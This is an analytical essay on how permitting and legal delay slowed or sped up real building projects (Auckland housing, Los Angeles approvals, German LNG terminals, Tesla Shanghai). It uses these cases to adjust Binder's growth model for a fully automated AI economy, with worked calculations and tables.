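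Murray and Helm correctly note that the estimate depends on how one extends a short trend, but this is also true of their own curve, and they call this kind of extrapolation unreliable. *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025) avoids trend lines by comparing Auckland with a "synthetic" Auckland, a combination of other parts of New Zealand whose permits per resident closely followed the real city's before the reform. By 2021, Auckland was issuing 12.2 permits per thousand residents, compared with 5.9 in the synthetic city. The paper attributes 52,200 of the 112,300 permits Auckland issued over seven years to the reform, an increase of 87% over the number expected without it.

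Permits overstate the city's gain in homes because some new buildings replace old ones. Donovan and Maltman cite property valuations that imply one demolition for every nine new homes. Government bodies' share of new homes also rose, from 3.1% in the ten years before the reform to 9.9% in the six years after, according to Greenaway-McGrevy's *Zoning Reform and State-Developed Housing in Auckland* (2024). At the higher share, they would have obtained only about 11,000 of the 112,300 permits, so private builders must account for most of the increase.

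The evidence for a large effect is therefore good, though its size is uncertain. Demand contributed to the increase, since homes in Auckland were already very expensive and probably sold for far more than they cost to build. Even so, after the reform the city permitted new homes equal to only about 3% of its existing stock each year, compared with an estimated 1.6% without the reform.

### California's backyard homes

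Since 2017, California has required cities to approve a small second home by right on many plots that already have a house. Later laws shortened the deadline for a decision to 60 days. *More Homes Faster, More Affordability*, from the California Department of Housing and Community Development, reports that cities issued 25,150 permits for these second homes in 2022 and 27,919 in 2023.

In Orange County, south of Los Angeles, local governments reported no accessory dwelling units (ADUs), which are small homes on the same lot as a main house, from 2000 to 2004. The Center for Demographic Research (2026) links the growth in ADUs there after 2016 to looser state laws, and counted a net gain of 1,696 in 2025. ADU permits rose by 40% that year, to 1,916, while permits for single-family houses fell by 20%, to 1,459, according to Orange County Business Journal's *Cotality data shows ADU and single-family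 home construction permits neck and neck*.

Builders in Los Angeles County completed more than 10,200 backyard homes in 2025, a record and 37% of all new housing there, Smart Cities Dive reports. But the county's total output fell by more than 4%, to 27,293 homes, so builders must have completed fewer homes of other kinds. By-right approval created a large market for one simple type of building on land that homeowners already had, but it did not make it easier to get permission for an apartment block.

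### Fast approval in Los Angeles

In December 2022 Karen Bass, the new mayor of Los Angeles, ordered city staff to decide within 60 days on projects made up entirely of affordable housing, which is reserved for people with limited incomes. Reviews of such projects had typically taken six to nine months, according to Connect CRE's *LA City Council Makes Mayor Bass’ ED1 Initiative Permanent*. The projects also skip public hearings and council votes.

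Under Mayor Bass' affordable housing plan in Los Angeles, developers submitted plans for roughly 42,300 homes and won approval for about 31,700, more than twice as many as in the previous three years, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Business Report's *How one US metropolis is tackling the lack of affordable housing*. Yet by June 2026 fewer than a quarter of the approved homes had building permits. Bisnow's *Fast Approvals, Slow Delivery* attributes the delay to high interest rates, construction costs and poor locations. Flemming (2025) reported in *Council votes to keep Bass' affordable housing plan* that when the council made the policy permanent in December 2025, it was unclear how many homes had been finished.

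If 23% of the 31,700 homes had permits, about 24,000 did not. Many of those projects already have planning approval and mainly lack money, so much cheaper construction could help them.

Cutting an affordable project's review to two months saves four to seven months, a modest 8–15% of the total if the project takes about four years, like the average apartment project in the city. Ordinary apartment projects spent a year and a half on approval, so the same deadline could shorten them by about a third. Developers would still need permits from several city departments, and *Executive Directive No. 19* (2026) from the Los Angeles Mayor's Office describes that system as fragmented and still "a barrier to development".

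### California's 2025 exemption for city housing

In June 2025 California passed AB 130, which exempts many housing projects on urban land from CEQA, the state's environmental review law. It also gives local agencies 30 days to approve or reject a qualifying project, according to *California Legislature Enacts Major CEQA Reforms for Housing-Rich "Infill" Projects* (Golub, Leaderman and colleagues, 2025). Developers must still consult Native American tribes with ties to the area and follow labour rules (SF Planning, *Housing Development Statutory Exemption (AB 130)*).

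The exemption could save even more time by preventing lawsuits. A CEQA case often takes two to three years to go through trial and appeal, according to *New California Laws 2026*, and the developer pays for the land and financing in the meantime. Opponents can still argue that a project does not qualify. In *California's AB 130 shapes CEQA exemptions, faster pathways to infill housing* (2026), the law firm Nixon Peabody expects disputes to shift to that question and reports that developers are already using the law.

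It is too early to count the resulting homes, because a project approved in autumn 2025 that took two years to build would open in late 2027.

### Germany's first floating gas terminal

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany depended heavily on Russian gas. Three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that the country would build terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship. The first opened in Wilhelmshaven on 17 December, less than ten months after the announcement.

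Parliament passed a special law, the LNG Acceleration Act, in ten days, according to Bird & Bird's *German LNG-Terminals*. Under the ordinary rules, deepening the harbour would have required a lengthy environmental assessment and public consultation, as Holznagel explains in *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus*. The text of the act, in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022), relaxes several requirements for floating terminals:

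- Officials skip the environmental assessment if faster approval could help to prevent or manage a gas crisis.
- The public has one week to inspect the plans, instead of the usual month, and one more week to object.
- Builders may start before they have submitted all their documents, if approval is likely.
- Officials may wait up to two years after approval to decide how the developer must compensate for damage to nature.

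Crews built the pier, pipelines and power lines in 194 days, according to Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time*. They had started before the act took effect on 1 June. IRS Aktuell (2025), the magazine of a German research institute, gives the start of construction as April in one place and 5 May in another.

The same act covered a second floating terminal in Wilhelmshaven, but that one took about 23 months, compared with seven and a half for the first. Construction began in June 2023, and the terminal entered service on 26 May 2025, according to Deutsche Energy Terminal's *DET successfully commissions innovative LNG terminal* (2025).

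A third project met stronger opposition. In February 2023 the energy company RWE announced a terminal off Rügen, a holiday island in the Baltic Sea. After large protests, the government moved the site to the island's port of Mukran, and a different company took over. The terminal began regular service in August 2024, 18 months after the announcement.

### Interstate 95 and Tesla's Shanghai factory

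On 11 June 2023 a petrol tanker caught fire under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and destroyed part of a short bridge. Traffic returned 12 days later. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, declared an emergency, which allowed the state to skip its usual bidding and contracting procedures. A contractor already working nearby started at once, and crews worked around the clock. They filled the gap with lightweight material made from recycled glass, paved over it, and left the permanent bridge for later.

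The emergency declaration probably saved little time on environmental review, because federal rules already exempt most emergency road repairs from long studies. The temporary design saved more time. In 2017 Georgia, also working on an emergency project, took about six weeks to replace a burnt section of Interstate 85 in Atlanta with a permanent bridge.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory quickly without an emergency law. It broke ground in January 2019, finished the main building in 168 days (usually counted as working days), and was making cars on a trial basis by October. The city provided state-owned industrial land, Chinese banks lent money, and local officials handled the permits quickly. China had also recently stopped requiring foreign makers of electric cars to share ownership with a Chinese partner.

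Tesla's next two car factories took longer than the one in Shanghai. The Texas factory took about 17 months from the start of construction to its first cars, and the one near Berlin took about 22. Tesla built much of the German factory under provisional permits and received final approval only in March 2022. Permits were a smaller obstacle in Texas, so much of the difference between Texas and Shanghai probably came from Shanghai's smaller first phase and faster construction work.

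| Project | Rules waived or relaxed | Time taken | Time for similar work | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelmshaven terminal | Environmental assessment, long consultation, complete documents before work starts | 7.5 months of construction | About 1–3 years for a floating terminal | State money, national priority, an industrial port |
| Interstate 95 | Ordinary bidding and contracting | 12 days to a temporary road | About 6 weeks for an emergency permanent bridge; often years for an ordinary one | Federal money, constant work, public land, a contractor nearby |
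| Tesla Shanghai | No emergency waiver; fast handling of permits | About 10 months to trial production | 17–22 months at Tesla's next two factories | Bank loans, city support, state-owned land |

### How much of the speed came from the law?

The best clue comes from the two terminals in Wilhelmshaven, which were of the same type and were built in the same port under the same special law. The second took three times as long to build, so the law alone cannot explain why the first was so fast. By 2023 the threat of a gas shortage had faded, and the second terminal also used a newer cleaning system, which may have added technical delays.

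Money mattered as well. Before the war, the energy company Uniper had dropped a plan for a terminal in Wilhelmshaven because it did not expect to make a profit. The crisis then made imported gas much more valuable, and the German state rescued Uniper and took over almost all of the company. If Germany had waived the rules a few years earlier, the terminal might still not have been built.

Los Angeles sped up housing approvals, and the number of approvals more than doubled. But there was not enough money to build, and most of the homes had not reached the building-permit stage by mid-2026. Auckland's reform produced far more construction because private builders could make a profit under the new rules.

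Governments also tend to choose simple projects for emergency treatment, or to simplify them. A floating LNG terminal is mostly a ship tied to a pier. A land-based German terminal covered by the same act was not due to open until 2027, according to the data company S&P Global. Filling a gap under a road is likewise easier than building a bridge, and xAI saved time in Memphis by using an existing factory.

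Even with perfect records, nobody could neatly divide the credit between lifting rules and faster construction, because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose a terminal needs 24 months for permission, then 12 for construction. Removing the permission stage alone cuts the total from 36 months to 12. Doubling the speed of construction alone cuts it to 30 months, and doing both cuts it to six. Waiving the rules saves 24 months in either case, but it makes the project three times as fast with ordinary crews and five times as fast with the quicker ones.

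For permanent projects, the cases support a speed-up of roughly one and a half to five times from all these advantages together. The low end comes from how much faster Tesla built another factory than its Texas one, and the high end from comparing the Wilhelmshaven terminal with a floating terminal that takes three years. Interstate 95 reopened faster still, but only with a temporary road. Where researchers can isolate the effects of lasting legal reform, they are smaller. Reform may have cut the time affordable housing projects take in Los Angeles by about a tenth, and it nearly doubled the number of building permits in Auckland. All these figures come from human crews, and legal changes would speed up building by a larger proportion if machines did the work.

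### What was lost or put at risk

The ship at Wilhelmshaven's first terminal releases chlorine close to the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. According to IRS Aktuell, the ship had failed to get a permit in Australia because it would have far exceeded the chlorine limits there. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued to have the chlorine system replaced, but in December 2024 Germany's top administrative court ruled that its use was lawful.

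Deutsche Umwelthilfe complains in *Widersprüche der deutschen LNG-Politik* (2026) that officials did not carry out an environmental assessment for any of the floating terminals, and so never examined their effects as a whole. An assessment might not have stopped the first terminal, but it could have led to a cleaner ship or better monitoring. IRS Aktuell argues that rushed projects are also more vulnerable to lawsuits, though the German terminals have held up well in court so far. In November 2024 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the permit for a terminal in Lubmin, on the Baltic coast, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller successfully represents Deutsche ReGas before the Federal Administrative Court*, an account by the winning side's lawyers.

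The risks were smaller in Philadelphia, where crews were restoring an existing road. Skipping competitive bidding may have raised the price, but each extra day of closure was also expensive. In Los Angeles, neighbours could no longer speak at a public hearing before the city approved an affordable housing project. Auckland residents have complained that new homes were built before the roads and bus services to serve them.

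Germany also risked building terminals it would not need. The act declared every project on its list necessary for the gas supply, so opponents had little chance to dispute that need during approval. The gas shortage never came, and by mid-2025 the Mukran terminal was using less than 10% of its approved capacity, although the economy ministry still considered it valuable insurance against another loss of supply.

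## What does legal delay do to forecasts of an automated economy's growth?

An economy that doubles every year has to add as much capital each year as it had at the start of that year. Germany's first emergency gas terminal alone took seven and a half months to build. The main forecasts of such rapid growth are based on how quickly machines could build more machines, and leave out the time builders would spend waiting for permission. Adding that time slows growth a great deal, although the economy could still double every two or three years. A legal cap on total building, or a ban almost everywhere, could slow growth much more, because it might stop growth from compounding.

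### How Binder's model works

The forecast of roughly annual doubling comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He sets out the calculation in a series of articles, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Record what each industry needs from the others. Government input-output tables show, for example, how many dollars of steel and electricity go into each dollar of cars. Binder uses American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries.
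2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs to produce a dollar of output a year, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace all workers with robots and computers, which the economy also has to make. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks.
4. Reinvest all output, so that nothing goes to consumers, and find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

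Suppose an economy has one industry, in which $100 of capital makes $200 of goods a year. Making them uses up $110 of materials, and replacing worn-out machines takes another $11. The remaining $79 becomes new capital, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. Because the new capital immediately helps to make more, the economy doubles in about ten and a half months.

With many industries, the equation is *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*, where *x* lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials an industry uses, *D* the worn-out capital it replaces and *B* the capital it needs. Only one mix of industries allows all of them to grow at the same rate *g* indefinitely. That rate is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann rate.

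The result depends on how many hours a week the machines run.

| How plants operate | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Day and night, as in a wartime emergency | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.26 | 0.55 |

American industry is not unusual in this respect. Binder repeated a simpler version of the calculation, with free labour, for 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data looked unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

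The wartime growth rate of 0.79 per year is an upper limit. It falls to 0.32, which means doubling in about 2.2 years, when Binder allows for costlier mining and energy, short construction times and a plausible amount of consumption. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would by itself reduce the rate from 0.79 to 0.45.

Legal limits on building matter a lot in this model because a fast-growing economy builds so much. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, and buildings and other structures make up about half of all capital.

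### The first doubling takes longest

Today's economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes many consumer goods and too few of the machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a shift towards making more of these machines while keeping consumption at or above its current level. He treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy.

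Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them now compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy output takes longer to double because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. If plants ran day and night and new capital were productive immediately, energy output would double in 2.4 years, again in another 1.4 years, and a third time in another 1.1. With realistic construction times, Binder expects the first doubling to take about four years.

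A construction lag is the time between committing capital to a project and the project producing anything. The table shows how the first doubling of energy output depends on that lag and on how much the economy saves.

| Most of its income the economy may save | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

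At the higher savings rate, a one-year construction lag more than doubles the time to the first doubling. Binder concludes that the first doubling could hardly take much longer than this without "very long construction lags or very low savings rates". Legal delay can cause very long lags, and new American power plants already wait years for grid connections.

Binder finds that the doubling time rises roughly linearly with the lag. If that trend continued, the first doubling would take nearly nine years with a two-year lag, even with full reinvestment. This estimate probably overstates the effect of permits, because Binder applies the same lag to all capital, including machines that need no permit of their own.

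### What slow construction does to the growth rate

Delay is expensive in a fast-growing economy because the delayed capital could have been producing returns to reinvest. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a dollar reinvested immediately grows to about $5 in two years, while a dollar tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing in that time.

In the first part of the series, Binder accounts for this by raising the capital each structure effectively requires. Faster growth makes waiting more costly, which in turn slows growth, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the cost of waiting are consistent. The table gives his results for plants running day and night.

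| Average lag for structures | Growth rate if equipment has no lag | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate if equipment has a half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.46 |

These lags are shorter than construction times because builders spend money gradually. The first materials sit unused for the whole construction period, while the last are in use almost immediately. A factory that takes two years to build therefore has an average lag of about one year. Binder thinks robot crews could finish most structures in three to six months, which would cut the lag to two or three months.

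In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets separate lags for each industry, Binder describes the fully automated case as "eliminating regulatory time entirely". He also leaves out the years that customers wait for items such as transformers, because he doesn't count a backlog of orders as manufacturing time. The resulting rate, 0.68 a year, is therefore an estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow if permits and other regulation caused no delay.

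The model does include some of the cost of regulation. Its data include the price of a factory that cost $1 billion in 2017, and that price already covered the fire stairs, pollution controls and legal advice that the rules required. The data also include the interest that investors paid while they waited. But at today's interest rates, say 5% a year, a two-year lag adds only about 10% to the cost of capital, far less than it would in an economy that doubled every year.

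The summary of Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, says that annual doubling holds "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The published model cannot support the claim about heavy regulation, because it has no term for permits or bans. Elsewhere, Binder writes that regulations "will undoubtedly slow deployment", but he does not estimate by how much.

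### Other forecasts leave out permits too

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar growth rate by simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They first note that American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Running the factories day and night under better management would cut this to a year or less.

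Davidson and Hadshar's second method starts from how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two, at great expense. After adjusting for this and for cheap AI labour, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year, though they say the first doublings could take "a few years".

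Davidson and Hadshar treat construction time as a minor problem, because companies have built ambitious factories in under a year "when people are really trying". The fast projects in Germany and Shanghai support this for single sites with strong government backing, but an economy that doubled every year would need thousands of such sites at once. They mention regulation only in passing, as one of several human factors that could slow an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers.

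In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, published by Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, but at least two years in most Western countries. They do not say how much of the difference is due to law. If we halve these times to get the average lag, Binder's table implies a growth rate of about 0.7 at Chinese speed and 0.6 at Western speed. The growth rates differ much less than the construction times, which are about three times as long in the West.

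Denain and Rivière also suggest that converting existing factories to make robots could avoid slow construction. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large factory in Louisville to make electric vehicles. Similar conversions would help with the first few million robots. But making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and suitable old factories would eventually run out. Denain and Rivière's forecast assumes that people do the building, so it does not cover the stage when robots build more robots.

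Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI automates work, raises output and pays for more investment. It makes rapid expansion of capital more expensive than gradual expansion, which could represent some legal friction. Users can also include land or another resource that the economy cannot produce, which could roughly represent a limit on where people may build. But nobody has used evidence about permits to set either feature. The rules *GATE* discusses apply to AI itself. Users can limit the size of AI training runs, and future versions may include laws that reserve work for human lawyers or judges.

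### When finished buildings wait for permission

No published version of these models includes the different ways a rule can delay building, so the calculations from here on are original. They start from Binder's wartime rate of 0.79 and change one thing at a time.

Delay does the most damage after a builder has spent the money. A finished solar farm may wait for its grid connection, or a government may stop work on a nearly complete wind farm, as happened at Revolution Wind. Some structures on California's high-speed rail line will have stood unused for more than a decade before it carries passengers.

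A simplified version of Binder's equation can estimate the effect. Half of all capital is equipment, which starts work immediately, and half is structures, which wait *L* years on average. Then

*g* × [½ + ½*e*^((*g* − 0.05)*L*)] = 0.79

The 0.05 is the interest rate already included in the cost of capital. With no lag, the bracket equals one and the growth rate is 0.79. With a one-year lag the formula gives 0.58, compared with Binder's 0.60, and with a two-year lag it gives 0.47, compared with his 0.49. The formula's results are within 0.02 of every figure in his table for equipment with no lag.

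Binder's table covers lags only up to two years, but legal delays can last much longer. With a five-year lag, growth falls to about 0.32 a year and the economy doubles every 2.2 years. With a ten-year lag, growth is about 0.23 a year and doubling takes 3.0 years. The average lag would be five years if every structure took two years to build and then stood idle for four more while its owner waited for permission to use it.

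Even in the ten-year case, growth would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. A rate of 0.23 means that output rises by about 26% a year, while the American economy usually grows by 2–3%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses "explosive" for growth about ten times as fast as today's.

Legal delay lowers faster growth forecasts more than slower ones. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that the maximum growth rate could reach 1 to 2 a year if producers dropped offices and other things that only human workers need, used cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brought back older methods that need less capital. The table applies a five-year lag for structures to three starting rates.

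| Starting point | Growth rate with no lag | Growth rate with a five-year lag | Doubling time with the lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power and batteries | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Binder's wartime rate | 0.79 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Twice that rate | 1.58 | 0.42 | 1.6 |

Doubling the economy's productivity raises its growth rate by only about 30% if legal delay still holds up new structures for five years. Once the delay is much longer than the time the economy would otherwise take to double, better machines mainly shorten the time between one delay and the next.

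### When builders wait before spending

Most permits come before a builder has bought much steel or concrete. Micron, for example, waited for its federal decision before it started building in Clay. In principle, this wait need not reduce the growth rate, because builders can apply years before they need the permit.

In a fast-growing economy, long permitting waits would force builders to apply for much more construction than they are carrying out. If an economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, doubling every 1.4 years, and permits take 4.5 years, it will be *e*^(0.5 × 4.5), or about 9.5, times as large when today's applications are approved. Builders would therefore have to apply this year for 9.5 times as much construction as they are carrying out. The projects awaiting a decision would add up to about 17 years of building at the current pace.

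With a shorter wait of 2.2 years, the recent median for a federal environmental impact statement, applications would need to cover only three times current construction.

Few companies would know 4.5 years ahead what to apply for. A firm would have to choose the site and size of a factory to serve an economy 9.5 times as large, perhaps using machines that nobody has invented yet. If the permit covers only one design, the factory could be out of date before construction starts. Broad permission, such as zoning that allows any factory within certain limits on noise and pollution, would solve much of this problem.

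Legal delay would also hold up the first wave of projects. If companies began applying for approval only once full automation had arrived, most new construction would start 4.5 years later. Growth could then proceed at its normal rate, but at any date the economy would be about 9.5 times smaller than without the wait. Converting factories from other uses or running them for longer hours could make up part of the loss.

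Even small early payments lower the growth forecast. If a builder has to spend 5% of a structure's cost on studies, deposits and site preparation 4.5 years before the rest, the same formula gives a growth rate of 0.61 instead of 0.79. Developers today would barely notice such a payment, but in an economy growing this fast, the same money could have multiplied more than tenfold in 4.5 years.

### When rules make buildings more expensive

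Rules that add cost are easier to include in a growth forecast than rules that cause delay. If they doubled the capital needed for every structure while equipment costs stayed the same, the economy would need one and a half times as much capital for the same output. Growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.53 a year, and the economy would take 1.3 years to double. If they added only 10% to the cost of structures, growth would fall to about 0.75.

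A five-year delay slows growth as much as a rule that makes every structure 3.9 times as expensive. Builders in a fast-growing economy would therefore pay heavily to avoid delay. They might offer neighbours generous compensation, or choose a design that costs twice as much if officials would approve it at once.

The formula is crude, and its results for lags of five and ten years go well beyond the range Binder tested. It gives every structure the same wait, although a warehouse usually needs fewer permits than a refinery. It also assumes that structures always make up half of capital. If delays made buildings scarce, companies would fit more machines into each one or put some outdoors, so growth would probably fall by less than the formula implies.

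Other simplifications make legal delay look less harmful than it would be. A late permit can leave a factory's machines idle along with the building. If equipment also waited five years, growth would drop to 0.27 a year instead of 0.32. The formula also assumes that every project eventually gets approval and that the economy already has the ideal mix of industries. Binder's results for energy suggest that delay hurts more during the first few years, when the economy is still building up that mix.

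These growth rates are too high for a real economy, because people would consume part of the output. Comparisons between the rates are more reliable than any single rate.

### When the law caps total building

An economy can keep compounding despite long legal delays if builders receive more approvals each year than the year before. A fixed cap on annual approvals prevents this. Suppose a fully automated economy has 100 units of capacity and the law allows 50 new units a year. Capacity can grow by at most 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third, and the rate keeps falling as the economy expands.

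| Capacity reached | Time since the last doubling, with the cap | Time since the last doubling, growing at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 400 | 4 years | 1.4 years |
| 800 | 8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,600 | 16 years | 1.4 years |

The capped economy takes 30 years to grow sixteenfold, and the uncapped one takes about five and a half. By the end of the 30 years, the capped economy is growing by only about 3% a year.

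The effect of a legal cap on growth depends on what it limits. If the law let builders add 10% to existing capacity each year, growth would still compound, though slowly. A limit on total floor space would eventually be stricter than a yearly quota, because construction would have to stop once every plot was full. Owners could still produce more in their existing buildings by running machines for longer or installing better ones.

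Few governments cap industrial construction nationwide, but a permitting system with limited staff can unintentionally have the same effect. Suppose an agency can decide only a fixed number of cases a year. If applications start at that number and grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, after five years the agency will receive about 12 times as many as it can process. The queue will lengthen every year, and approvals will rise only if the agency gains staff, uses AI to do more of the work or stops reviewing some projects.

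### When most places ban it

Binder expects that if some places restrict automated industry, it will move to others. If a permissive region started with 5% of the world's capacity and grew at a rate of 0.5 a year, while bans kept the other 95% from growing, the region would match the rest of the world in 5.9 years. It would take 9.2 years if the region started with 1%, and 13.8 years if it started with 0.1%.

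At first, the bans would still greatly slow the growth of world capacity. After two years, the permissive region would be 2.7 times its original size, but world capacity would have risen by less than 9%. It would take about six years to double, compared with 1.4 years if every region grew as fast as the permissive one. After that, the permissive region would make up most of the world economy, and the bans elsewhere would have little further effect on the total.

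All of this depends on whether the region can get the inputs it needs. The economy in Binder's model makes all its own inputs and does not trade, so a region growing this way would need its own mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations, or suppliers willing to expand with it. A small country with permissive laws might have none of these.

Suppose the region has to import one essential material from the places with bans. It needs 4 units of the material a year for every 100 units of its own capacity, and those places can supply at most 2 a year in total. The region would stop growing when it reached 50 units of capacity. If it started with 5 of the world's 100 units, it would get there after 4.6 years, when the world economy was 45% larger than at the start. To keep growing, the region would have to find a substitute, learn to use less of the material or persuade a supplier to allow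 more production.

A ban on robot factories may delay rapid growth by only a few years if it exempts one region with enough land, energy and minerals. A ban on new mines wherever an irreplaceable mineral is found could stop that growth, even if every country allowed robot factories. For forecasts of an automated economy's growth, the typical wait for a permit matters less than whether the number of approvals can keep rising and whether any essential input comes only from places that refuse to produce more.

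## Would AI or large profits remove the legal limits?

The estimates of growth under legal delay are based on unchanged rules. Governments might relax the rules if automated industry could bring enough money or military power, and AI could help officials apply them faster. But for about half a century, expensive cities have passed up large gains from building, and residents have begun using AI to write objections.

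### The argument that someone will say yes

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the spread of automated industry but thinks stopping that spread would be very hard. An automated economy needs no local workforce, so companies could build it almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would take them to a neighboring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries banned them, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots.

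Fast growth strengthens this argument. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, so a government that refused automated industry could see its country fall far behind before the next election. By contrast, voters in San Francisco have never seen another city grow that much richer in two years by allowing more apartments.

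In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion about rules on AI itself. They judge it "unlikely" (by their definition, a 10–33% chance) that regulating the training and use of AI would block explosive growth. They do see some reasons to expect effective rules: training advanced AI takes large data centres that governments can find and inspect, copyright law could cut off training data, and a frightening accident could build support for strict limits.

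Erdil and Besiroglu find stronger reasons to doubt that restrictions on AI would last. Governments would fear falling behind their military rivals, and the economic gains could be far larger than those from any recent invention. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also keep reducing the cost of training a given AI system, so enforcing a ban would take more and more surveillance. They therefore expect AI rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has not stopped more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

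Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

These arguments apply less well to building rules. Unlike software, a steelworks cannot be moved across a border in seconds, is easy to see, and does not get smaller as algorithms improve. The English example supports Binder's claim that industry would spread to other countries, but it does not show that a town would fail to keep a factory out. Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether more valuable technologies face shorter regulatory delays, and Binder's argument depends heavily on the answer.

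### Why towns turn down large gains

Housing suggests that a large gain is not enough to remove legal limits. Permission to build a house on a quarter-acre plot near San Francisco has been worth over $400,000, yet local governments still withhold it.

Suppose a new apartment block would benefit 500 future tenants by $20,000 each, or $10 million in total, and cost 200 neighbours $10,000 each, or $2 million in total. The block is worth building, but the neighbours vote in the town and most of the future tenants live elsewhere. If the tenants' gain rose to $200,000 each, the neighbours would still lose $10,000 each and have the same reason to vote no.

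Automation could make local refusal more likely. Many towns accept a factory's noise and traffic because it brings jobs, but a fully automated factory would bring hardly any. It could still pay local taxes, but data centres do too, and hundreds of towns and counties still tried to pause or ban them in 2026.

A town that refuses a factory also loses very little of the wider benefit, because its residents can still buy the cheap goods made in factories elsewhere. Each town therefore has a reason to refuse and hope that others accept, even if every resident wants the goods.

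### Does the comparison with housing hold?

Robot factories, like data centres but unlike homes, can be built wherever they are welcome. One permissive region could be enough if it had all the inputs the factories needed. Local opponents would therefore find it harder to stop factories than to stop housing.

It is a better guide to the grids, railways, mines and ports that factories depend on. A county that welcomes a steelworks cannot approve a power line through the next county or a mine in another state. More factories would need more of these connections, and more of the connections would have to cross places that did not want them.

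Permissive places may also become stricter, as Texas did when it paused approvals for data centres in 2026. If industry doubled every year, a permissive county would have 16 times as much after four years, and residents who liked the first factory might oppose building more.

The relocation argument is therefore stronger for countries than for towns. A large country can contain most of the inputs an automated economy needs, and its government would notice if a rival pulled ahead. Its ability to respond would depend on its power to overrule the people who live near the projects.

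### Payments, special zones, overrides and war

Large profits would let developers pay for consent. In New York, SL Green won approval for One Vanderbilt partly by agreeing to improve the neighbouring station. In the apartment example, the developer could pay each neighbour $15,000 and still leave most of the gain for the tenants.

But offering payments can also reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear-waste store nearby. About half said yes. When the researchers also offered each resident thousands of dollars a year, support fell to about a quarter. Some people may have seen the money as a bribe or a sign of danger. Payments would probably work better for a factory, which is less frightening than nuclear waste.

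A special zone lets a government relax rules in one area without changing them everywhere. China created one in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, in 1980, and offered foreign companies lower taxes and simpler rules. The area was then mostly farmland and small towns, and now has more than 17 million residents. A democracy could try something similar on desert or old industrial land, where few neighbours would object. The zone would still need power and transport from outside.

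National and state governments can also take decisions away from local ones. Under Britain's Planning Act 2008, ministers decide whether to approve large power stations, ports and railways in England, after an examination that lasts up to six months. *How do you get a housing permit in California?* (Christopher, 2026) describes a "torrent of state laws" that California has passed to speed up housing approvals. Yet some people in Los Angeles still earn a living by steering projects through the city's permit system. The city can also still refuse some permits, and in September 2026 its council voted to withhold rebuilding permits for a warehouse (Molina, *Lineage warehouse permits*, 2026).

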